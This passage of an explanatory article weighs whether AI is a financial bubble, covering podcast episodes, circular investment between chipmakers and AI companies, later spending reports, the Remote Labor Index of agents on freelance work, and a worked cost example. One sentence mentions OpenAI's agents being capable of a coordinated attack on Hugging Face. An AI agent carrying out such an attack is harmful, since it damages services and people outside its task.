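Hern was later a guest on *Oh God, What Now?*, a British politics podcast. The episode's title is a question about whether AI will kill us all or make us rich, though AI could do both or neither. This title and those of the Guardian's episodes don't show what Hern himself thinks.

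### The doubts of 2024 in hindsight

*Today in Focus* later returned to the subject in *Is AI a bubble that's about to pop?*, presented by Nosheen Iqbal with Blake Montgomery as the guest. By then the worry had spread from AI companies to the whole economy. According to a published summary of the episode, Montgomery was concerned that seven technology companies made up a large part of the American stock market, and that AI companies and chipmakers were investing in one another.

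Such circular investment can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement makes sense if customers come later, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer. Cahn had expected the harm to fall mainly on investors, but the summary of Montgomery's episode compares a possible AI crash with earlier financial collapses that did much wider damage.

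The AI boom did not end in 2024. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (2025) said money was "still pouring in", although Oracle's shares had plunged after it reported rising AI costs. Continued spending does not show that the earlier spending paid off, however. In August 2026, Chatham House's *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026) still called AI a "money pit" for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

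The idea that the technology had plateaued has held up much less well. Developers later trained models that work through a problem before answering, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were capable of the coordinated attack on Hugging Face that Hinton cited.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in that first test met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Whether an agent is worth using depends heavily on this rate, but an agent can save a client money well before it succeeds on most projects.

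A client might have a project that a freelancer would do for $600. In this example, an agent's attempt costs $20 and paying someone to check it costs $50, both invented prices, and the client hires the freelancer if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is $70 + 0.975 × $600 = $655, so trying the agent first wastes money. At 40%, the average cost would be $70 + 0.6 × $600 = $430, saving the client $170 per project. The AI company would receive $20 and have to pay for its chips and electricity from that. It could charge more if it had the only agent that good, but competitors with similar agents would keep the price down.
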